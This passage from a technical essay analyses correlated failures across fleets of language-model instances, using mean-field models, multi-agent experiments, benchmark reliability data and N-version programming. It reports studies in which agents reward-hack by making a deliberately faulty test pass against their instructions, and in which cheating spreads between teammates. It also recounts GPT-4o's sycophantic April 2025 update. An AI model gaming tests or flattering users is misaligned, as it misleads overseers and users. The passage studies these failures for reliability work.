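When b is 0, no instance affects any other, and the two calculations agree. The probability that one instance fails then depends only on what happens to that instance, not on whether the others fail at the same moment or at different times.

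Averaging a rate can still cause an error in a fleet without interaction, but for a different reason. It treats a rate that is fixed for the whole day as if it were redrawn at random at every moment. Suppose a hidden flaw raises a from 0.001 to 0.01 in one release out of ten, with b = 0. The true single-agent probability is 4.3%, while the averaged rate of 0.0019 gives 4.5%. The error would be the same for an operator with a single instance.

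When instances interact, sharing a cause of failure affects each instance's risk, because that risk depends on how many others are faulty and when. The hidden flaw in b made the averaged check too optimistic, and the fleet-wide fault made it too pessimistic. An operator who doesn't know the kind of shared cause therefore cannot correct for correlation by adding a fixed safety margin.

Shared causes and interaction can also reinforce each other over time. *Default Clustering in Large Pools* (2013) compares four versions of the loan model: independent firms, contagion only, a common risk factor only, and both together. When an unusually large number of firms default in the version with both, the common factor matters most at first and contagion matters most later. Similarly, when a shared event makes 10% of the fleet's instances faulty at launch, the fault spreads from them and brings the total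 to 58%.

Answering questions about several agents requires their joint distribution, even when b is 0. With the fleet-wide fault and no spread, one instance fails within a day with probability 6.9% under either calculation. Two given instances both fail within a day with probability 4.7%, about ten times the 0.48% expected if they failed independently. An operator who runs a second instance as a backup for the first needs this joint probability.

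The expected faulty fraction of the fleet always equals the single-agent probability, because the instances are exchangeable. With the hidden flaw in b, an operator can therefore use 16.5% to budget for the average number of repairs over many releases. But 16.5% is far from what any single release needs, since nine out of ten releases need repairs for about 9% of their instances and the tenth needs them for 82%.

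## Experiments with populations of copies of one language model

The examples so far use made-up rates. Three recent studies measure how copies of real language models influence one another, and one of them derives a mean-field equation from the models' output probabilities.

### The naming game

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had language models play the naming game, a standard model of how a group arrives at a convention. At each step, two random agents from a population of N each output one of two words, such as *White* or *African*. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent's prompt contains the rules and that agent's last five encounters, but not the fact that the agent belongs to a population.

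The agent's state is its memory. Each encounter has four possible outcomes, because the agent and its partner can each output either word. A memory that holds up to five encounters therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states, including the empty one.

Calling a language model for every choice in a large population would be too expensive, so Flint and colleagues extracted the probabilities that a model assigns to the two words in each memory state and stored them in a table. They did this for Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen's QwQ-32B. Each simulated agent looks up its memory state in the table and draws a word at random with those probabilities. The simulated populations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

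Let q(i) be the probability that an agent in memory state i outputs word 1. When it meets an agent in state j, the four outcomes have these probabilities:

```
agent outputs 1, partner outputs 1:   q(i) q(j)
agent outputs 1, partner outputs 2:   q(i) (1 − q(j))
agent outputs 2, partner outputs 1:   (1 − q(i)) q(j)
agent outputs 2, partner outputs 2:   (1 − q(i)) (1 − q(j))
```

(In the preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) give the last line as (1 − q(i))q(j). This must be a misprint, because the four probabilities would not add up to 1.) Each outcome leads to one new memory state, since the latest encounter enters the memory and, if the memory is full, the oldest drops out. P_k(i,j) is the probability that the agent in state i ends up in state k. If x_k is the fraction of agents in state k, the mean-field equation is

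```
dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)
```

In one unit of time, each agent has one encounter on average. The first term counts the agents in state k that have an encounter, and the double sum counts the agents that are in state k after an encounter.

The game satisfies the assumptions of the limit theorems. Each encounter involves two agents, any two agents are equally likely to meet, and all of them start with an empty memory. The right-hand side is a polynomial in the fractions, so it is Lipschitz.

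### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 24-agent groups for each model on each of eleven word pairs. The group's choice often differed from what an agent with an empty memory preferred. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference. GPT-4o and Llama agents leaned towards *Mexican* over *American*, and their groups settled on *Mexican* more often than that leaning alone would suggest. Interaction could also create a preference, as when groups of agents with no leaning between *White* and *African* favoured *African*. It could even reverse a preference, as when groups of agents that leaned towards *straight* more often settled on *gay*.

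The direction depended on the model. With the pair *her* and *his*, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 populations converged on *her*, while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on *his*, even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for these effects to mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences rather than a departure from human values.

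As the population grew, one word won more and more often. For GPT-4o with *White* and *African*, the figures were:

| Agents | Probability that the group settles on *African* | Covariance between two agents' final words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | about 0 |

The covariance in the last column follows from the probability in the column before it. Once a group has reached consensus, practically all its agents use the same word, so the covariance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of *African*. Observing one agent's word reveals everyone else's in a group of ten, but adds no information in a group of 1,000 because the outcome was already certain. The dependence between any two agents thus disappears as N grows, which is propagation of chaos in a population of language-model agents.

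The population size at which these effects appear varies greatly. Llama groups always chose the same word from the pair *short* and *tall* with only two agents, whereas QwQ-32B groups needed about 10,000 agents to do so for *Black* and *White*. With *straight* and *gay*, the reversal in Llama groups appeared only with six or more agents. An operator who tested a few small groups could therefore misjudge how a large one will behave.

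The mean-field equation explains the pattern. It normally has two consensus states, one for each word, and a consensus state is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favoured word's consensus is stable or both are. In the preprint, Flint and colleagues list both as stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. When both are stable, the equation's starting point determines which word wins. A large population that starts with empty memories follows the equation's solution to the favoured word, while chance can push a small one to the other word. A large population that started with different memories could also end at the other word, so a mean-field check would need the right initial fractions as well as the right model.

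A few populations never agreed. When Llama agents chose between *less* and *more*, both consensus states were unstable, and large groups kept using both words.

### A chain for one instance

Flint and colleagues use their equation to explain what groups do. They do not check a time-bounded property of a single agent, but their equation contains everything needed for such a check. An agent has encounters at rate 1, and its partner is in state j with probability x_j(t). The agent therefore moves from state i to a different state k at the rate

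```
Σ_j x_j(t) P_k(i,j)
```

This is the time-inhomogeneous Markov chain of the fast simulation theorem, with 1,365 states and rates that come from a language model's choice probabilities.

The rates simplify further. A partner's memory affects the agent only through the word that the partner outputs. Let s(t) be the probability that a random partner outputs word 1:

```
s(t) = Σ_j x_j(t) q(j)
```

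An agent in state i then has four possible moves, with rates q(i)s(t), q(i)(1 − s(t)), (1 − q(i))s(t) and (1 − q(i))(1 − s(t)). The population affects the chain only through s(t).

As an example, take the property "within 20 units of time, the instance has, with probability at least 0.9, a memory filled entirely with the favoured word". With the label *settled* on that one memory state, it becomes

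`P≥0.9 (F≤20 settled)`

A program would first solve the 1,365 population equations to get s(t). It would then make the settled state absorbing and solve the forward equation, which is another 1,365 equations, starting from the empty memory. An exact check is infeasible because the number of possible combinations of state counts for 1,000 agents has about 700 digits.

A game with a shorter memory can be worked out by hand. Suppose an instance remembers only the word from its last partner. After receiving A it always outputs A, after receiving B it outputs B with probability 0.8, and with an empty memory it outputs either word with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented. Let e be the fraction of agents with an empty memory, z the fraction that last received B, and w the probability that a random partner outputs B. Then

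```
w = 0.5e + 0.8z
de/dt = −e
dz/dt = w − z
```

Together these give dw/dt = −0.2w, so w(t) = 0.5e^(−0.2t), and B gradually dies out. An instance that has not just received B receives it at rate w(t). The probability that it does so within the five units of time after t is

```
1 − exp(−∫ w(u) du)     with u from t to t + 5
```

An instance at the start of the game has a 79% probability of receiving B within 5 time units. At time 10, the probability is 19% for an instance whose last partner output A. The formula `P<0.2 (F≤5 received_B)` is therefore false at the start, and becomes true at about time 9.8 for an instance whose last partner output A. As in the fleet with spreading faults, the answer depends on the starting time.

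### Separate draws from one table

Flint and colleagues designed the simulated agents to be independent in the way the theorems require. Every agent uses the same table, but each draws its word separately.

Flint and colleagues checked the table against direct runs of the models, using the set-up of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), in which a language model generates an answer at every encounter. For Phi-4 with *his* and *her* and a memory of three encounters, they generated 1,000 answers for each of the 64 full memory states and compared the frequencies with the stored probabilities. The two differed significantly, at the 5% level, in four states. Chance alone would produce about three such differences, and all four were small.

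They also compared whole groups in three cases, two with Phi-4 and one with Llama. The fraction of directly run groups that settled on a given word was close to the simulated fraction. But each directly measured fraction comes from only 50 runs, or 20 for Llama, so its standard error can be as large as 7 percentage points, or 11 for Llama.

This is good evidence that the table reproduces the model's behaviour in the game, but it is not evidence about hidden flaws in the weights. If Phi-4 has a flaw that affects its choice of words, the flaw will affect both the table and the direct runs, so the two will still agree.

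### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studies agents that have no memory, receive no reward and choose between two options with meaningless names. Half of the group starts with each option. At each step, one randomly chosen agent receives a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and replies with the option it supports.

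Let m be the fraction of agents that support the first option minus the fraction that support the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option turned out to follow a simple curve:

```
P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))
```

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The constant β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent tends to join the majority. If 60% of the others support an option, an agent chooses it with probability 0.60 when β is 1 and with probability 0.77 when β is 3. The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports that all ten models tested follow this law, though the preprint lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception.

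Physicists know the same formula from the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom's magnetic direction pulls on every other's and β is the inverse of the temperature. The mean-field equation is

```
dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m
```

If β is below 1, the group stays near an even split. If β is above 1, an even split is unstable, and the group moves towards a large majority for one option.

A large majority is not yet full agreement. For large β, a fraction of about e^(−2β) of the agents supports the minority option at any time. With β = 2 that is 1.8%, or about half an agent in a group of 30 and 18 agents in a group of 1,000. The small group soon reaches a moment with no dissenters, while the large one practically never does. The limit comes where the expected number of dissenters is about one, which means β = ½ ln N:

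| Model | Largest group that can agree fully | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested | at least 3.5 |

The group sizes come from ScienceAlert's report on the published study. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, and none of the tested models is newer than mid-2024, so the limits on group size are probably higher for current models.

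The ability to count does not explain the differences. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the majority in a group of 20, but when asked only for the most frequent letter in a list of 201, it was right 97% of the time.

In this experiment, the majority force β falls as the group grows, perhaps because the list in the prompt gets longer. This matters for a mean-field check because the limit theorems assume that an agent's rates depend on the occupancy measure and not on N. Someone who measured β in a group of 50 and put it into the equation for 1,000 agents would be using the wrong rates. The naming game avoids this problem because an agent's prompt contains at most five encounters, however large the population is.

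The other is the balanced start, m = 0. The solution of the fluid equation stays there, so in the limit an agent keeps choosing each option with probability 0.5. Each agent makes one choice per unit of time on average, so with β = 3, the probability that it changes its choice at least once between times 10 and 15 is 92%. But a real group of 1,000 agents leaves the even split after about two units of time and settles near full agreement. The true probability, calculated from the same equation, is about 1.5%.

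The theorem is still correct, because a large enough group would stay near the even split until time 15, but that group would need more than 10^26 agents. In any realistic group, small random imbalances decide which option wins, and the agents become almost completely dependent.

A group with two stable states may also be hard to bring back from the wrong one. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in later work, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), populations of individually aligned agents settled into stable misaligned states through conformity alone. De Marzo also said that reversing the conditions that caused the shift did not simply undo it.

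### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies reward hacking, which is closer to the faults that an operator would worry about. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave instances programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. He instructed them not to write special code for passing particular tests, and to report any task that they could not complete as specified. An instance cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

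The study comprises 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an instance once for each round it works. Most of them used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its instances worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put instances in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

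These two groups may differ in more than what they saw, because some problems lead to more cheating than others, and a team with one cheater is more likely to be working on such a problem. Another experiment avoids this by planting the cheats. With no cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat, 96% did. A single cheat therefore has a very large effect, but part of the gap between 4% and 94% probably comes from the problems and the instructions.

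Other models reacted differently to one planted cheat in the record. GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, compared with 9% without it, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, compared with 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the fleet example's terms, b depends on the model and can be zero.

A record that every instance reads does not fit the mean-field assumptions well. In a fleet of 100,000 where each instance adds one entry, one cheat is a fraction of 0.00001 of the entries. If every instance read the whole record and one cheat were enough to raise each instance's probability of cheating from 44% to 96%, that probability would jump as soon as the fraction rose above zero, so it would not be a Lipschitz function of the occupancy measure. A single agent would change the behaviour of the whole fleet, and its influence would not shrink like 1/N.

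To study how cheating spreads through larger populations, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw only six neighbours' previous code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. It reached only 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

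Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. Not all of the cheating was copied, however. The 11% is about 21 of the 191 agents in a network that were not planted, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the early cheats must have had some other origin. Vaid tested one explanation in a separate experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty. A model of these networks would therefore need a spontaneous rate of cheating as well as a rate of spread, like the a and b of the fleet.

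### What six neighbours do to even mixing

In a mean-field model, each agent responds to the whole population, so every honest agent faces the same risk at a given moment. In Vaid's networks, an agent's risk depends on its six neighbours, so two honest agents in the same network can face very different risks. The overall share of cheaters gives the average risk, but an operator who knew an agent's neighbours could predict its behaviour much better.

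The arrangement of the links also affects how many honest agents see a cheater. If 30% of a population cheats and an agent has six random contacts, the probability that it sees at least one cheater is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. When an agent's neighbours are also one another's neighbours, cheaters tend to be linked to each other, and fewer honest agents see one. Vaid's results are consistent with this, as cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, though Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

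In a much larger network, two distant agents might be almost independent, but neighbours would still depend on each other. With six neighbours per agent, one agent has about a sixth of the influence on each neighbour, whether the network has 256 agents or a million. Dionigi and Keliger's error estimate includes the terms 1/√N and 1/d, where N is the number of agents and d is the number of neighbours each one has. For 256 agents with six neighbours each, these terms are about 0.06 and 0.17, so the number of neighbours already limits accuracy more than the number of agents does. A mean-field check would suit a fleet better if each instance read the work of hundreds of others chosen at random, and each of those had only a small effect on it.

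### A common cause that never varies

All three studies show that when instances interact, one instance's output can change another's behaviour, sometimes drastically, and that testing a single instance in isolation can miss the change. None of them is designed to measure the effect of a shared cause. That would require drawing a common factor at random for each run, but in these studies the experimenters chose the model and the instructions.

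We can still estimate some results of such an experiment from the published figures. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a fleet plays the naming game with GPT-4o or with QwQ-32B. A large enough population always settles on *his* with GPT-4o and on *her* with QwQ-32B. Each agent therefore has a 0.5 probability of settling on *her*, but any two agents always agree, so their correlation is 1 whatever the size of the fleet. In the experiment with *White* and *African*, by contrast, the correlation disappeared because the model was known.

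One sentence in the instructions can also be a shared cause. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. If an operator did not know which version was in use and thought both equally likely, the conditional probability of cheating would be 0.44 or 0.06, with a variance of about 0.037. Dividing this by the variance of a single instance's outcome, 0.25 × 0.75, gives a correlation of about 0.19 between any two instances, even if they never exchange a message.

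The programming problem is another common factor in Vaid's networks. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network again had a planted cheater. The same model with the same rules had produced an outbreak on the first problem. An operator who estimated the rates from one problem would therefore be badly wrong about the other, and two problems are too few to show how much the rates vary across the tasks that a real fleet might receive.

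## Measurements of errors that models and copies share

In Vaid's networks, the choice of programming problem determined whether cheating broke out. Software engineers found in the 1980s that one hard input can similarly make many programs fail together, even if the programs share no code.

### Programs written separately

N-version programming is meant to make software reliable. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the majority's output is used. The method relies on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each fails on one input in a thousand, two given versions should fail together on one in a million. Interest in the method has returned now that language models write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

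Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and another 17 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand.

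Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Students who had never discussed the work made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson point out that their result comes from a single application, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

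Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. Of all the programs people might write for a specification, let θ(x) be the fraction that fail on input x. The input acts as a shared cause, so the covariance between the failures of two randomly chosen programs is the variance of θ. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, however low the average failure rate is. In one of their invented examples, a program fails on one input in 5,000 on average, but on a few inputs up to a tenth of all programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, reaching that rate takes 17 versions.

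### Copies on the same prompt

For copies of one model, θ(x) is the probability that the model fails on prompt x. Suppose the model fails with probability 0.05 on 80% of prompts and with probability 0.8 on the other 20%. Its average failure rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20.

If two instances get the same randomly chosen prompt, they both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13. If they get two unrelated prompts, they both fail with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, because the difficulty of one prompt is independent of the difficulty of the other. The correlation between their failures is about 0.56 with the same prompt and zero with unrelated prompts, although the instances have the same weights in both cases.

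A second copy is therefore a poor backup. If one instance fails on a prompt, another fails on it with probability 0.13/0.20, or 65%. Voting hardly helps either. A majority vote of three copies fails on 18.5% of prompts and a vote of five on 18.9%, and the rate rises towards 20% as more copies are added. Most copies fail on a hard prompt, so a larger vote makes the wrong result more likely there. In some of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, adding versions beyond a certain number also made the system worse.

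The zero correlation on unrelated prompts assumes that we know the model's average failure rate. Suppose that one release in ten has a hidden flaw that raises this rate from 0.20 to 0.40. Two instances of a randomly chosen release then have a correlation of about 0.02, even on unrelated prompts. A correlation this small still matters in a large fleet.

### One model run many times

Researchers can measure the correlation between copies by giving one model the same questions repeatedly. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between questions:

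```
ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance between runs)
```

When each run either passes or fails, this equals the correlation between two runs on the same randomly chosen question. In the example above, it is 0.56.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. Level 3 is the hardest:

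| GAIA level | Questions | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.304 | 0.629 |

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation between runs as a sign of reliability, since a single run then gives a good idea of what the model can do on a question. But a high correlation also makes a second instance less useful for catching the first one's failures. GPT-5 failed 55.8% of the time at level 3. With a correlation of 0.629, a second run will also fail about 84% of the time on questions where the first run failed.

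Some of the variation in these runs came from outside the model. The searches could return different results, a run that took more than 120 seconds counted as wrong, and another language model graded the answers. This noise usually lowers the correlation, so the model itself may be more consistent than the table suggests.

More recent tests also show that runs agree substantially but not completely. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times on each of 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, the results for 18% to 46% of tasks varied between pass, partial credit and fail across the five runs.

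In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark of particle-physics software tasks, ten model deployments each attempted 28 tasks five times. In 82.5% of the 280 deployment-task pairs, all five runs had the same result. If every task were equally hard and a deployment passed 70% of the time, that figure would be about 17%.

A single intraclass correlation can combine runs that make no genuine attempt with genuine attempts that score poorly. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that a run may finish without a genuine attempt, for example because the agent used the wrong specialist model. The paper therefore measures separately how often runs make a genuine attempt and how much the scores of those attempts vary. This matters for a fleet because the two kinds of failure may have different shared causes.

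A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable piece, so two copies given the same prompt should produce the same output. But small rounding differences between computations can change which piece the software takes when two are almost equally probable, and the two texts then diverge.

The runs in *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web interfaces, come close to this case. Four models each attempted 278 tasks twice under settings meant to be deterministic, and their pass rates changed by at most 1.4 percentage points between runs. These small changes may come from the interfaces as well as the models. A stable pass rate is weaker evidence than identical outputs, because two runs can pass the same number of tasks but fail different ones.

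### Whether different models fail differently

An operator might try to avoid shared failures by using several models instead of copies of one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares the two options on multiple-choice questions. Repeated samples from the best single model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy had an average error correlation of 0.42. Mixing models therefore reduces the dependence between errors but leaves much of it.

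*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong option. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions), they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if wrong answers were random.

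Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off for ordinary programs, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked them independently.

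In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a single measure that reflects both how often two models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match. They ran 38 models five times on each question in ten benchmarks and paired the runs of different models. Among pairs with at least one wrong answer, they counted those in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for each model's error rate and for how often the other models gave those wrong answers.

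The average pair scored about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Pairs whose free-form writing had the most similar patterns scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. This failure measure covers only pairs of different models, although the five runs would also allow a comparison of each model with itself.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models share no bias. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

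But both errors are measured against the same outcome, so they can correlate even when the forecasts are independent. Suppose that two forecasters always answer about 50%, each with a separate random deviation of ten percentage points, and that half the events happen. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are too low when an event happens. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

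A Colombian law benchmark gives a more direct measure of how much dependence between models' errors lowers the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions at temperature zero. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. If the models had failed independently at their individual rates, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

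For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Every model missed the other five, partly because of problems with the benchmark. One question depended on a document that the models did not receive, and Manrique and colleagues class another as ambiguous. Bad questions can therefore cause shared errors that do not reflect a flaw in the models.

### When everything fails at once

Pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate how often a larger group fails together. Suppose that two fair coins decide whether three instances fail. The first instance fails if the first coin lands heads, and the second fails if the second coin does. If the third fails when the coins match, all three fail together with probability 1/4. If it fails when the coins differ, all three never fail together. In both cases, each instance fails half the time and every pair is independent. Pairwise measurements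 therefore cannot distinguish these cases from each other or from three fully independent instances, which would all fail together with probability 1/8.

Chen measured the size of this problem for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%) wrong. Chen then used the error rates and pairwise correlations to fit a standard statistical model in which each outcome depends on one common factor and some separate noise. The fitted model predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1% of the questions, too low by a factor of 2.5.

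On a harder set of mathematics questions, the factor was 8.3. Much of the increase occurred because the fitted correlation was lower, which shrinks the prediction. At the same correlation as in the first set, the factor would be 3.3. For 18 models on programming problems, the factor was 3.1. These figures are uncertain because they are based on 17, 13 and 5 questions that every model missed, and a mistake in an answer key would count as a failure of every model.

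The number of models matters as well. For two models the prediction was right, and the gap widened as the group grew. Chen explains this with a simple mixture. On a small fraction π of questions, all the models fail together, and on the rest each fails separately with probability α:

```
P(all m models fail) = π + (1 − π) × αᵐ
```

As m grows, the second term vanishes, leaving only the first. With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, and ten models all fail on 5.0%, as would a hundred. The fitted model's prediction instead keeps falling towards zero.

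Question format affects the floor. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions of this kind, every model failed on ten of them. With four options and dozens of models, some model will often guess correctly, but such guesses are little help with open-ended work.

### How much 10,000 runs reveal

Correlated runs contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If each of n outcomes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, Chen gives the classical formula for the variance of their average:

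```
σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)
```

The average of m independent outcomes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

```
m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

| Correlation between any two runs | Effective size of 100 runs | Effective size of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 50 |
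| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation ρ between runs is 0.1, 10,000 runs give about as much information as 10 independent ones. A million runs would give hardly any more, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

This also determines how much the failed fraction of a fleet can vary. If each of 10,000 instances fails with probability 0.15, independent failures would give the failed fraction a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between failures, it would be about 11 points. A mean-field limit that predicts a single value for this fraction would be badly wrong, even though 10,000 is large compared with the populations in the earlier simulations.

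Testers can partly avoid the problem by spreading their runs over many prompts. For the model with a same-prompt correlation of 0.56, 10,000 runs on one prompt estimate the average failure rate less precisely than two independent runs would. Making 100 runs on each of 100 prompts is equivalent to about 176 independent runs, and making one run on each of 10,000 unrelated prompts is equivalent to the full 10,000. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise recommend that testers with a limited budget test as many questions as possible before adding repeats.

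An operator who wants to know how often releases have a hidden flaw has to test many releases, because running more prompts on one release does not show this. Suppose one release in ten fails 40% of the time and the others 20%. Then 10,000 runs on unrelated prompts easily show which kind the tested release is, but they sample only one of the possible releases. As an estimate of the average failure rate over all releases, they are about as precise as 47 independent runs.

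### From benchmark scores to a running fleet

The correlation between copies depends on the mix of prompts as well as the model. Eckhardt and Lee weight each input by the probability that users will supply it, whereas a benchmark uses a fixed set of inputs. If only 2% of a fleet's prompts are hard, instead of the 20% in the example, the same model's average failure rate falls from 0.20 to 0.065 and its same-prompt correlation from 0.56 to 0.18. An operator who used the benchmark's correlation in a model of the fleet would overstate the dependence in this case, but would understate it if a hard prompt suddenly reached every instance.

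Some benchmarks also exclude failures that a fleet would share. Sediqin and colleagues leave out runs that failed because of exhausted credit or a broken test environment. This makes sense when measuring an agent's ability, but in a fleet, an exhausted account or a broken environment may be what stops thousands of instances at once.

Benchmark scores also don't show when failures happened, and a mean-field check needs failure rates per hour. In the earlier fleet example, a shared event did far more damage at launch than at the end of the day, but it would look the same in a table of passes and fails.

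Repeated runs of these benchmarks can help an operator estimate how much the spontaneous fault rate varies between tasks. But each run works alone, so the results cannot be used to estimate b, the rate at which faults spread between instances. That requires experiments with interacting instances or timed records from a running fleet.

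## Failures observed in deployed systems

Companies seldom publish timed records of a whole fleet, but they publish accounts of some failures. These accounts are a poor basis for estimating rates, though they show which assumptions behind a mean-field check fail in practice, and how.

### An update that reached every instance

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

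Conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT therefore ran on the same flawed weights that weekend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's user base as 500 million people a week, which is not a count of people harmed. OpenAI published no estimate of how many replies were sycophantic.

OpenAI chose the date of the update, and a change at a known time creates no correlation, so this was not a fleet-wide jump at a random moment. The uncertainty was in how the new version would behave. This makes the event an example of a hidden flaw, and it violates the assumption that an agent's rates depend only on the occupancy measure. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people before OpenAI noticed the flaw, but every instance that received the new weights would still have had it.

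Conversations with different users hardly affect each other, so sharing a flaw made little difference to the risk in any one conversation, but it affected how many could go wrong in the same week.

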